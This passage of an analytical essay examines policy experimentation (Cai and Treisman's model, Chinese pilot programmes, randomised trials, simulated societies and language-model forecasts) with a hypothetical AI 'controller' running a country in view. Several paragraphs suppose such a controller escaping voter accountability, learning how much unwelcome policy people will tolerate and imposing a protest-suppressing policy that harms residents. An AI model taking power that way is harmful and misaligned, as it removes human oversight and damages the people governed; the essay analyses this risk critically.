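Cai and Treisman find that, over most of the range of their model, elected central governments experiment too much and separate local governments too little. The gap widens with the number of districts. With the first set of numbers and 51 districts, the planner would run 15 trials. An elected central government would run at least 25, because a candidate who proposed fewer would lose to a rival who ran trials in 25 districts for the benefit of the other 26. If the districts acted separately and could not agree on who should go first, each would have a chance of under 2 per cent of experimenting. The country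 would average about 0.9 trials and have a roughly 40 per cent chance of running none.

A centre can also choose better trials. Separate districts may all pick the policy that looks most promising. If all three districts in the worked example tried the same policy, and it worked everywhere or nowhere, the total would fall to 1.5. A central government would have them try different policies. To test how speed limits affect accidents, it could space the limits evenly across a range, whereas uncoordinated districts might all choose similar ones. Governments whose voters compare them with their neighbours also have a reason to hide how they cut costs, while a centre that authorised the trial does not. Cai and Treisman quote John Stuart Mill: "Power may be localized, but knowledge, to be most useful, must be centralized". Local governments also run some experiments that a centre would rightly stop,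 such as relaxing pollution controls when the smoke blows into a neighbouring district.

Cai and Treisman doubt that the United States owes its policy innovations to federalism. Of the 30 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, it was the 23rd to pass national laws on pensions, disability insurance and survivors' benefits. Even if the first state laws are counted instead, it ranks only about 18th. In Canada, Saskatchewan is credited with pioneering public health insurance in the late 1940s. The national government had already tried to introduce it during the Depression, but the country's highest constitutional tribunal ruled that the subject belonged to the provinces. It tried again in 1945 and could not get the provinces to agree.

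These cases show that federations were slow to adopt a policy other countries already had. They are much weaker evidence about how well federations discover new policies. Germany had introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, so the centralised countries that moved faster than Canada could see how a rival government's policy had worked.

Divided governments also experiment less in the model, which is an unexpected argument for dividing power. Chief Justice William Taft wrote in 1921 that the Constitution was meant to "prevent experimentation with the fundamental rights of the individual". Cai and Treisman think this restraint may be worth more than the discoveries it prevents when failures do serious harm, lessons from one place don't apply elsewhere, or voters strongly dislike risk. This weakens the case that a controller would do better than rival governments by running more trials.

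### What the planner has to be like

The figure of 11.3 is for the planner, and a controller would match it only if it shared several properties that Cai and Treisman assumed the planner has. One is that the planner, like everyone else in the model, already knows which untried policies exist and how likely they are to succeed. Only the outcome of each trial is uncertain, so the model concerns how many policies to try. Hayek's argument for competition was about ignorance of the options themselves, which the model does not address.

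The worked example also assumes that everybody sees whether a trial succeeded and agrees on what success is. Neither was true of the American officials who declined to learn about policies from the opposing party. Such prejudice hurts rival governments by making copying rarer. A single planner has no opposing party to ignore, but its errors affect more places. Suppose it runs all three trials in the example and mistakes one failure in five for a success. A policy that looks successful then has a 62.5 per cent chance of being one, and the expected total drops from 11.3 to 3.4. If the planner adopts an apparent success nationwide whenever it finds one, it imposes a failure on the whole country about 29 per cent of the time.

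Separate districts that misjudged results as often as a single government would do no better on average. At that error rate, a lone trial is no longer worth running, so no district would start one. But three governments that judge separately will not always make the same mistake at once, and if one district kept its old policy, the others could still see what they had given up. A two-period model doesn't capture these advantages because it ends before they could affect the outcome.

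Districts disagree more deeply about what counts as success when they want different things. In an extension of the model, left-wing districts value a trial of universal health insurance more than right-wing ones do, and right-wing districts prefer to try harsher criminal penalties. A candidate for central government gives supporters the trials they like and gives other districts the trials most useful to those supporters, which may be the ones the other districts' own voters like least. Rubin and Feeley allowed for this case by exempting disagreements about rights from their argument.

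The assumption that matters most for a controller is the planner's objective. Cai and Treisman define the planner as maximising the summed welfare of all voters. An elected government comes close to this only because it needs votes, and, as the table shows, it departs from it whenever it can win without somebody's vote. A controller needs no votes, so neither the threat of removal by voters nor the need for a majority makes it serve their welfare.

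In the second version of Cai and Treisman's model, voters judge incumbents by results. Local governments never run trials that are unlikely to succeed and harmful if they fail. A central government runs them only if it is not too sure of winning re-election with its present policy, so a ruler certain to stay in office has nothing to gain from a trial in this model. A controller in that position would experiment only if its own aims gave it a reason to.

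Cai and Treisman note in a footnote that where voters do not constrain a government, competition between districts can sometimes discipline it, for example by pushing it towards the tax rates that voters prefer. They set this possibility aside by assuming that voters constrain governments at both levels. Their comparison therefore omits the main benefit of competition between jurisdictions under bad rulers.

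A controller would also learn things from its trials that the planner has no use for. The political lessons Livermore describes in *The Perils of Experimentation* include how to campaign. A controller has no elections to fight, but it could still learn from a trial how much of an unwelcome policy people will tolerate and in what order to introduce the parts.

Better experimental design makes a mistaken objective more dangerous. Suppose a controller's objective is public order, and it counts any policy that stops protests as a success worth 10, although the policy leaves each district's residents 4 worse off. At the odds in the worked example, one trial has a 25 per cent chance of finding such a policy, and three well-designed trials have a 58 per cent chance. If the controller finds one, it applies that policy everywhere.

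## What have centrally run policy experiments shown?

The planner in Cai and Treisman's model can see whether each trial has worked, but a real central government has to find out from local officials, who have their own reasons for wanting a trial to succeed. China has the largest record of such trials. Since the 1980s, its central government has regularly tried policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally, and economists have studied the records to see how well it learned from the trials.

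### From trial point to national policy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called the Chinese method "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments try out solutions, often inventive ones, while a central authority protects them, decides which lessons apply elsewhere and keeps every region under its control. The method began as a makeshift in the 1940s, when the Communist Party lacked the capacity to carry out land reform everywhere it ruled, so it went region by region and adjusted the policy along the way. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made this a standing principle of government in the 1980s and 1990s, and officials describe it as moving "from point to surface".

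A ministry first publishes guidelines for an experiment, then assigns it to certain provinces or asks for volunteers. The provinces usually pass it on to particular cities or counties, each of which publishes its own plan. The ministry may then add more waves of sites. If it likes the results, it names some sites as demonstration zones for the rest of the country to study, and eventually issues a national policy. If it doesn't, it usually stops expanding the experiment but rarely cancels it formally.

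Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, reconstructed 633 policy experiments in China from 19,812 government documents. Ninety-eight central ministries and commissions took part between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years and had more than two rounds, and about 54 per cent became national policy. The central government therefore dropped nearly half the policies it tested, which suggests that the trials affected its decisions. But in 31 per cent of cases it had set a timetable for national adoption before the trial began, so some trials were closer to a formality. The documents leave out local initiatives that never won central backing, so they can't show how many good ideas the central government ignored.

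### Where the trials took place

The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of the experiments, tells ministries that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang compared income per person at the trial sites with income elsewhere in the year before each trial. The trial sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, compared with about half expected under random selection. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in about half the experiments, compared with one in ten expected under random selection. Economists use the term *positive site selection* for choosing trial sites that are better placed than average, which makes the policy look better than it is.

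The pattern held within particular fields. Ministries tried out farm policies in places with unusually high farm output, and tax policies in places with unusually high revenue. China tested carbon trading from 2011 in five big cities and two provinces, all among the country's most developed. It extended the policy nationally in 2021 after that single round of trials.

Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the selection to incentives that conflicted with the centre's stated aims. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one gained nothing. Cities whose leaders could still hope for promotion joined more experiments. When a former provincial official became a minister, that ministry assigned 29 per cent more experiments to his old province. The centre also had a motive besides learning, since it tended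 to avoid cities with recent unrest, where a new policy might well work differently.

Once a trial had begun, local governments helped it along by raising spending in the relevant field by about 5 per cent, and by more where the leader's career prospects depended on the trial. Spending did not rise in the same way elsewhere when the policy became national, so the trial had tested the policy together with extra money that the rest of the country did not get.

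Wang and Yang tested whether China's central government allowed for local conditions when it judged policy trials. They looked at changes in the trial sites that had nothing to do with the policy. Counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and how much they earn depends on how flat their land is and on national interest rates. If a county's land revenue doubled during a trial for these reasons, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a trial city happened to get a new leader whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the chance of a national roll-out rose by 7.1 points. Neither change made the policy better, but the central government gave the policy part of the credit.

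These mistakes affected places that had not taken part in a trial. Those that resembled the trial sites gained most from the resulting national policy. Since the sites were mostly rich, the process tended to select policies that suited rich regions. Across the policies that went national, the effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller outside the trial sites than it had been inside them.

Part of that drop would happen even with perfectly chosen sites and honest officials. A government that adopts the policies with the best trial results will pick some that were merely lucky, and their luck will not carry over to the roll-out. The figure also covers only local economic growth, which is not the main aim of many policies. If it is anywhere near right, it still weakens the case for Cai and Treisman's planner, whose advantage in the worked example disappeared once a copied success kept less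 than about 46 per cent of its value. The Chinese policies kept 26 per cent of their apparent value. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, since the Chinese trial results were inflated to begin with, but a planner who assumes that lessons transfer perfectly is assuming too much.

All these figures come from the 2021 working paper. The journal article, Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), keeps the three main findings: most experiments used favoured sites, local politicians made efforts during the trials that nobody repeated at roll-out, and the central government was "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the results. Wang and Yang did not study whether China would have done better without experiments, and a country that skipped the trials would also have adopted the policies that failed in them.

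One long trial in China revealed problems with a reform that had looked good in its early results. From the early 2000s, the government let provinces bypass cities and deal directly with counties, which gave the counties more control over their budgets. The first counties were rich, and their economies benefited. The government then added more counties in waves, increasingly in poorer places, and the poorer counties did worse under the reform than before. Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had no net effect, because gains in some counties would have cancelled losses in others. After more than a decade and trials in more than 1,100 counties, the central government ended the experiment without adopting the reform nationally. If it had judged the reform after the first two years, as it judged carbon trading after one wave, it would have seen only the counties that benefited.

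### Choosing able sites on purpose

Running a pilot in a rich place can make sense. A pilot can test whether a policy can work at all, or what it would do everywhere. Drug companies first test whether a drug can work, in well-run hospitals with carefully chosen patients. A government with a complicated new insurance scheme may likewise want to start where the officials are competent, so that a failure probably reflects the scheme rather than the office that ran it. If the scheme fails even there, the government can safely drop it, but a success is much weaker evidence of how the scheme would do everywhere.

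There is some evidence that Beijing reasons this way. In *Fixed effects as generated regressors*, Huang (2026) found that counties specialising in grain were more likely to become sites for China's trials of insurance against farming catastrophes, which began in 2017. Huang reads this as support for the view that the government picks experienced counties as "model sites", whose good practice others can copy. But the paper is mainly about a statistical method and uses the insurance scheme only as an illustration, and crop insurance is about the policy for which a government is most likely to choose sites by skill.

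Wang and Yang had tested this explanation across all the experiments they studied and found little support for it. If the government wanted able sites for difficult policies, complicated experiments should have had the most favoured sites, but simpler experiments run by a single ministry had slightly more favoured ones. Sites were also more favoured for policies the government was unsure about than for policies it had already decided to adopt, even though it had most to learn from a fair test of the uncertain ones. Wang and Yang also simulated a government that chose sites only to get good results in the trial, given its existing beliefs. Even this government seldom chose sites as favourable as the real ones.

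Choosing able sites is sensible only if the government then discounts the results or follows up with ordinary sites. The stronger objection is that in China, trials at favoured sites were more likely to lead to national policies than trials at representative ones, especially for policies the government had been least certain about.

The American states that DellaVigna and Kim found adopting laws first were more typical of the United States than the sites Chinese ministries picked for policy experiments were of China, even though nobody had chosen those states as test sites.

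### Soviet experiments

The Soviet Union also ran local experiments, and its best-known cases show the centre interfering with them in a different way. Eduard Shevardnadze, Georgia's party leader, reformed the republic's farms in the 1970s, and Cai and Treisman add that Moscow also let him try private commerce. They cite a biography's account of spectacular harvests, which does not compare Georgia with a similar republic that kept the old system. Shevardnadze later became Soviet foreign minister, which fits the Chinese pattern of promoting successful experimenters, though a single career is weak evidence.

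In industry, a chemical plant at Shchekino, south of Moscow, got permission in 1967 to keep its wage budget fixed while it cut staff, and to share the savings among the remaining workers. Productivity rose, and the authorities encouraged other enterprises to copy the scheme. But ministries took back much of the money from plants that had cut staff, so managers elsewhere learned that they would be punished for succeeding. The scheme worked only while the planners kept their promise, and the Shchekino result could not show whether they would keep it at other plants.

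### Local initiative under Xi Jinping

Most of China's new policies began with local governments. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) used 3.7 million documents to trace 115,679 policies from 2004 to 2020. They found that 82 per cent of the policies that cities carried out had started as local initiatives, and about three-quarters of these spread between local governments without explicit central action. So for most of this period, local governments in a one-party state worked somewhat like the American laboratories.

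Local leaders had a career incentive to experiment. Before 2013, a leader who scored one standard deviation higher on Luo and colleagues' index of innovation, which gives credit for being early with policies that later spread, was 8.2 per cent more likely to be promoted. When the leader who had introduced a policy left office, other cities adopted it about 42 per cent more slowly, apparently because nobody was left to advocate for it. Leaders who competed for the same jobs were slightly less likely to copy one another, since copying a rival's policy would make the rival look good. A one-standard-deviation rise in rivalry cut the chance of copying by 1.2 per cent. Luo and colleagues give the example of Beijing, which rejected Shanghai's well-regarded auctions of car licence plates.

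Within three years of Xi Jinping taking power in late 2012, innovating no longer helped a local leader's chances of promotion. Each standard deviation increase in early adoption of central policies, which had made no difference before, now raised those chances by 7.8 per cent. The share of centrally promoted policies in the average city's programme rose from about 30 per cent to 42 per cent. A typical central policy used to reach about ten cities in its first three years, and after 2013 it reached nearly three times as many. Local documents also began to follow central wording much more closely. Under the old incentives, Zhejiang had ranked first in the country on the same innovation index while Xi was its party secretary in the 2000s.

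Luo and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of centralisation using industrial policy, where they could measure how well a policy suited local suppliers and investors. In a summary of the research, also titled *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), they report that centrally promoted industrial policies fitted local conditions 18 to 22 per cent less well than local ones. For example, central orders to build wind farms in provinces with little wind left behind unprofitable facilities. One benefit of centralisation was that officials would copy a central policy without worrying that a rival would get the credit. Luo and colleagues estimate that the costs were more than four times the benefits and put the lost output at about 400 billion yuan. This calculation is rough, covers one field of policy, and leaves out reasons for central control that output does not measure, such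 as national security.

Other researchers deny that experimentation has declined. Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, read the opening passages of more than 3,000 regulations that ten cities issued between 2010 and 2019. The share that authorised, called for or built on local experiments dipped at some point between 2012 and 2014, but by 2019 it had risen in nearly all the cities. They argue that officials now have to experiment, because Xi has repeatedly ordered local governments to innovate and officials have faced punishment for "inaction" since 2015. In the southern city of Foshan, the director of the commerce bureau advertised government jobs for foreigners in 2013, to help attract investment, and asked for formal approval three months later. The commerce ministry then held Foshan up as an example. In Ganzhou, a poorer inland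 city with little history of experimentation, even a cautious official close to retirement experimented.

The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Heffer and Schubert count documents that mention trials, pilots and models, including trials a city was told to run. Luo and colleagues look at who thought of a policy and how far it spread. A government that orders its officials to experiment may get many experiments, most of them on subjects it has already approved. In Wang and Yang's count, new centrally run experiments fell from a peak of 76 in 2013 to roughly half that by 2020. They attribute part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of local offices that local governments had previously run. Those ministries went on to launch fewer experiments. *Institutionalized trial and error* argues that the trials have become more rule-bound since the early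 2010s but still serve as a laboratory.

Whichever reading is right, local governments had little say in the change. The central government had encouraged them to compete in inventing policies, and when it began to reward obedience instead, there was no other authority to keep rewarding invention. A central government may also run trials for reasons other than learning. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024) examines how Chinese pilots are also used to communicate with the public about policies that may prove controversial.

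### What happens to randomised trials at scale

A lottery would have prevented several of the Chinese problems, because ministers could not have favoured their old provinces and ambitious officials could not have volunteered. Predictions from randomised trials about other places still go wrong, and several large studies have measured by how much.

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a scheme run by the company Opower, which sent American households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Energy companies adopted it one after another and tested it in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 sites to predict the results at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. The first companies to sign up tended to serve environmentally minded areas, where customers responded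 more, and companies usually started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Each of the first trials was a sound measure of the effect at its own site because households were assigned at random, but the sites themselves were not chosen at random.

Selective publication can mislead in a similar way. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as clearer letters or reminders to get people to use public services. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised take-up of what they promoted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or about 8 per cent. Nudge trials published in academic journals had reported an average increase of 8.7 points, or about 33 per cent. Wang and Yang cite the comparison as a case of effects shrinking at scale, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute about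 70 per cent of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, a bias made worse by the small size of many academic trials. Most of the rest came from differences in the kinds of nudge.

In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) used 635 papers on 20 types of programme in developing countries, such as cash grants and school meals, to test how well one study predicts another. For the typical programme and outcome, using existing results to predict whether the programme would help or harm in a new study would give the right answer about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Some of the wrong predictions come from small effects that chance can push either side of zero, so true reversals are less common than the error rate of about 39 per cent suggests. Vivalt also found that programmes had smaller effects when governments ran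 them than when academics or charities did.

A trial in Kenya shows why a programme's results can depend on who runs it. Earlier research there had found that pupils did better when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, and the government planned to hire 18,000 of them. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi, Mwabu and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial within the national programme. Some schools got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, others got one through the education ministry on the same terms, and a third group got none. Test scores rose by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the charity's schools and did not rise in the ministry's. Differences between the teachers explained little of this. The teachers' union had opposed the creation of 18,000 insecure jobs, and under political pressure the ministry hired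 and paid teachers late, while the teachers came to expect permanent posts.

Nobody could have predicted this from the small trials, because they were too small to provoke opposition. A union has no reason to fight over a few dozen teachers. Any policy that takes something from an organised group is likely to meet more resistance as a national programme than as a pilot, and researchers cannot detect that resistance beforehand by choosing different pilot sites.

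### How many regions a trial needs

The trials above could count millions of people because each household or school was a separate case. Experiments on whole regions have far fewer cases. Suppose a controller is testing whether a new system of property law raises economic growth. It cannot give one family the new law and the family next door the old one, so it randomly chooses which regions get the new law. Even with ten million people in each region, the trial has in effect only one observation per region, because people in the same region share its harvests, industries and accidents.

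The smallest effect that such a trial can reliably detect is

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

where n is the number of regions in each of the two groups and σ is the standard deviation of growth between regions, that is, how much they differ for reasons unconnected with the policy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the policy does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real effect. Both are conventional choices.

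If regions' growth rates have a standard deviation (σ) of 2 percentage points, the smallest detectable effect (d) with 10 regions in each group is 2.8 × 2 × 0.447, or about 2.5 points of growth. Solving for the number of regions in each group gives n = 2 × (2.8σ/d)², so detecting an effect of 1 point takes 2 × 5.6², or 63 regions in each group.

| Regions in each group | Smallest detectable effect on growth |
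|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 points |
| 15 (half of China's 31 provinces) | 2.0 points |
| 63 | 1.0 point |
| 96 (half of the world's countries) | 0.8 points |
| 166 (half of China's 333 prefectures) | 0.6 points |

Very few policies raise growth by 2.5 points a year. An extra 1 point a year would be a historic success, since after thirty years it would make a region 35 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been, but a trial with 10 regions in each group would miss it four times in five. Estimates from the trials that did detect it would be too high, because only an observed gap of about 1.75 points or more counts as significant. Those estimates would average about 2.25 points. Part of the shrinkage that Wang and Yang measured in China could have arisen this way without anybody cheating.

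A controller might ignore statistical significance, since it has to choose one policy or the other, and simply adopt whichever did better. With 10 regions in each group and a true effect of 1 point, it would choose correctly 87 per cent of the time, which is much better than the formula suggests. But many new ideas are bad. If a quarter of untried policies added 1 point to growth and the rest subtracted 1 point, 31 per cent of the policies the controller adopted this way would be harmful.

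Comparing each region with its own past performance helps only a little. Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Even with a correlation of 0.3, adjusting for past growth would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 2.5 points to about 2.4.

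Smaller units would supply more cases, and China has 2,853 counties. But a county cannot have its own currency, trade policy or courts of final appeal, and rival countries differ most on institutions of this kind. The number of sites also limits how many questions a government can study. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 British survey that counted well over 100 pilot schemes in five years and raised the concern that the country might soon run out of places without one. One region can take part in several trials at once if the controller assigns regions to each trial by a separate lottery, but this works cleanly only when the policies do not affect one another, and tax and welfare rules clearly do. Comparing ten complete systems of government at 63 regions each would take 630 regions.

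### Faults that an AI controller could remove

An AI controller could avoid much of what went wrong in China. It could choose trial sites at random from the whole country and adjust for land windfalls and changes of leadership, as Wang and Yang did using public documents. It could keep a complete record of its trials, including dull results as well as striking ones. If the same software ran both the pilot and the national programme, there would be no handover like the one in Kenya from a charity to a ministry. Whether outsiders could check that the controller did these things depends on whether an independent judge can exist inside a single system.

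Career incentives would be harder to remove. If the controller is a group acting through an AI system, its members may still have protégés and home provinces to favor. Even an AI system with nobody to please has to rely on people or other software to run the trials. If it rewards them for good results, they have the same reason as a Chinese mayor to spend a little extra during the trial. Paying them regardless of results removes that reason, but they may then put in little effort, which can make a good policy look useless. Wang and Yang end by noting that the ambition that makes officials willing to experiment also distorts what their experiments show.

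The controller's power would help with some political obstacles. It could ignore a union like the Kenyan teachers' union and carry out the programme exactly as piloted, but it could then miss useful information. The Kenyan government could learn from the union's resistance that many teachers expected to be worse off, which test scores did not measure. The controller might also share the Chinese government's reluctance to hold trials in restless cities, since any ruler may prefer not to try new things where people are already angry.

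Better statistical methods can extract more information from 20 regions, but there are still only 20, each with one history. The controller could redraw boundaries to create more regions. However, the smaller the regions, the more people, goods and money flow between them, and the less each one resembles a separate society.

These flows distort trials in both directions. Suppose a tax break lures factories from neighbouring regions, raising growth by half a point in the trial regions and lowering it by half a point in the comparison regions. The trial would show a gain of 1 point, but the national gain would be zero. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo, Gurgand and colleagues, 2013) measured this kind of effect in a French trial of help for young job-seekers. The trial randomly varied the share of eligible people who received help across 235 local labour markets,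 from none to all of them. After eight months, people who received help were more likely to have a stable job, but partly at the expense of those who did not, and the overall benefit was very small. A controller could copy this design whenever it liked, but the design compares whole labour markets, so it needs hundreds of them. For policies that move factories or bank deposits across a continent, there may be no unaffected regions to compare.

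Slow effects would also remain a problem. The average Chinese experiment lasted a little over two years. A change in how schools teach reading takes about twenty years to affect wages, and a change in pension rules may take forty to reach the people who planned their lives around it. A controller that never faces an election can wait longer than a minister, but a forty-year trial keeps some regions under the worse policy the whole time. People who know their region's rules are temporary may also save, build and have children differently from people who expect the rules to last. To decide sooner, the controller would have to rely on early signs, such as test scores in place of wages, and it could learn from its experiments which of these to trust only after the forty years had passed.

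## Could simulated societies stand in for real ones?

A controller with only 20 regions, which would have to wait 40 years to learn what a pension rule does, would have good reason to run the experiment on a computer. A simulated society can have as many regions as the computer can handle, all identical except for the policy being tested. It can also produce results without the 40-year wait, and no real pensioners lose money if the policy fails.

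The controller would build a simulated population that matches the real one in age, income, work, family and location. It would give each simulated person some way of making decisions, add the institution it wanted to test, and let the population work, save, have children and move house for several decades. It would repeat the run many times to average out luck, score the results against its objective, and do the same for each of the other institutions. It would then adopt the institution with the highest score, or run real-world trials of the best few.

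The difficult step is giving the simulated people a way to make decisions. In an agent-based model, the traditional kind of simulation, a programmer writes the rules, such as "save a tenth of any pay rise". *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that the programmer must then anticipate every factor that might affect people's choices. Newer simulations use a language model to play each person. A researcher might describe a 58-year-old nurse with a mortgage and a sick husband, and ask what she would do if the pension age rose by two years. Because the model was trained on so much text by and about people like her, its answer may include factors the researcher overlooked. According to the same paper, though, researchers have seldom calibrated such simulations against what real populations did.

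Even a poor simulator could be useful, because it can compare so many policies. Suppose a controller simulates 1,000 policies whose true effects on annual growth average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the simulator's errors are random and just as large, the policy with the highest score will appear to add about 4.6 points but actually add about 2.3. That is far better than a random pick, and about a point short of the best policy on the list. If the errors are three times as large, the top-scoring policy will still add about 1 point on average. But if most untried ideas are bad, so that the average policy on the list lowers growth by 1 point, that 1-point gain disappears. A simulator's errors are also unlikely to be random. One that overestimates how readily people obey will overrate every policy that depends on obedience, and too many of those policies will rank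 near the top.

### The planning board

Economists argued over a version of this idea before electronic computers existed. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises the dispute. Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories, mines and land could not tell which production plans were wasteful, because nobody would buy or sell those things and so they would have no prices. For example, a railway can go through a mountain or around it. The tunnel takes more labour, while the detour takes more steel and, every year afterwards, more fuel. Market prices express labour, steel and fuel in one unit, and Mises thought a planner would have no substitute for them.

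Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for each material, tell factory managers to treat it as given, and watch what happened. If coal cost 10 a tonne, and factories ordered 100 tonnes while the mines supplied 80, the board would raise the price. At 11, orders might fall to 90 and supply rise to match, and the board would keep that price until the next shortage or surplus. This board experimented on the real economy, but in a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that he would now answer Hayek by putting the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second.

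Hayek had already argued in 1945 that nobody had the figures to put into the equations, even if solving them was not the difficulty, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes from day to day. One of his examples was a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. A ministry's list of these ships would be out of date by the time the ministry had compiled it. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to put it into words.

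*The AI Economist* (2020), by researchers at the software company Salesforce, used machine learning to design taxes for a simulated economy. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money, learning by trial and error what paid best, while a simulated planner learned which income tax rates gave the best combination of equality and productivity. Its taxes beat a leading formula from economic theory by 16 per cent on that measure. The workers learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less, although nobody had programmed them to. When real people played a version of the simulation as an online game, the learned taxes did only about as well as the formula on the same measure, but better on one that gave extra weight to the poor.

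### A planner that never lost

Fernández Salguero's own contribution is a test of a simulated planner against simulated markets. It appeared in June 2026 as a single-author preprint. Each artificial economy has 150 sectors that use one another's products, so the planner has to work out how much of everything to make in order to deliver what people want. If mining a tonne of coal uses up 0.2 tonnes of coal, for example, delivering 100 tonnes means mining 100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125. For all sectors together the calculation is

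x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where d is the list of final demands, A records how much of each product every sector uses, I is the identity matrix (the equivalent of the number 1), and x is the list of outputs required. The planner observes demand with an average error of about 3 per cent.

In the ordinary market, 140 firms set their output according to the profit they expect, and prices rise with shortages and fall with surpluses. A stronger version, the "meta-market", adds smoother prices and more hedging against shocks. A separate program scores each outcome on eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet demand for essentials, inequality and pollution, and combines them using many different sets of weights. Lower scores are better.

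| | Average loss, ten main worlds | Average loss, five further worlds | Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Meta-market | 0.27 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Ordinary market | 0.31 | 0.31 | 78% |

The planner won in every world and under every set of weights. It also won in 100 additional worlds. An automated search found no shocks that would reverse the order, though it took only 18 steps for each of five types of economy.

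Fernández Salguero then looked for the reasons. The program had assigned firms to sectors at random, and in a representative world 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7 per cent, had no firm. Random assignment would be expected to leave about 59 sectors empty (150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰). No firm could start making a missing product, however high its price rose, so the simulated markets lacked the main way in which real ones end a shortage, while the planner set a target for every sector.

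The judge was less independent than it looked, because it took its figures for six of the eleven losses, including corruption and administrative cost, directly from the planner and the markets. The planner's rights violations were fixed at zero, whatever the shock. Only the planner had a rule that pushed the supply of essentials towards 94 per cent of demand, which the judge rewarded. The planner also received a summary of the local information that Hayek thought a planner would struggle to collect. One omission helped the markets, whose firms could produce without buying materials.

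Fernández Salguero concludes that the exercise verifies the software but provides no reliable evidence about real planning. That seems correct, although the whole programme ran in about seven seconds, so Lange was right that arithmetic would not stop a planner. The 100 extra worlds are the more useful warning for a controller. They all came from the same program and so had the same empty sectors, which made them weaker confirmation than they appeared. A controller that already believed in planning would have little reason to look for those empty sectors.

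### How well language models predict people

A better simulator would have to predict what real people do, and researchers have begun to measure how well language models can. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in all. These experiments show randomly chosen groups different messages or questions and compare their answers. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, play participants from across the population, and calculated the effect of each message from the simulated answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They were also accurate for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not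 just recalling results. But they consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared 156 of these predictions with a forecast that no message has any effect. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. But after allowing for sampling error, GPT-4's predictions were within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect in only 58 cases, while a forecast of zero was that close in 72, because many of the real effects were small. GPT-4's predictions did contain information, since they were that close in 16 of the 84 cases where the forecast of zero was not, and a model that ignored the messages would have been that close in fewer than two.

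Much of the error came from exaggeration, which is easy to correct. The original predictions had 10 per cent less squared error than a forecast of no effect. When Shao and colleagues shrank them by a factor learned from the other experiments, they had 66 per cent less. A controller could do the same if it had enough real experiments of the right kind, but the correction may not carry over to the next model. Shao and colleagues also simulated two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. Real participants' beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.35 standard deviations, while those of people played by Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, shifted by 0.07. Shrinking that prediction would have made it worse. Shao and colleagues singled out this result after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated.

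The most accurate forecasts so far come from asking models directly for a trial's results, without simulating the participants. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave these plans to several models, without internet access, and asked them for the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that used the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

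A controller could use such forecasts to save its scarce trial regions for the questions with the widest ranges. The forecasts would help most with policies like those in the sample, which had to be planned in detail and measurable in standard units. Vivalt acknowledges that such policies may be the easiest to predict. One question asked how a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of trials like that but hardly any of new constitutions.

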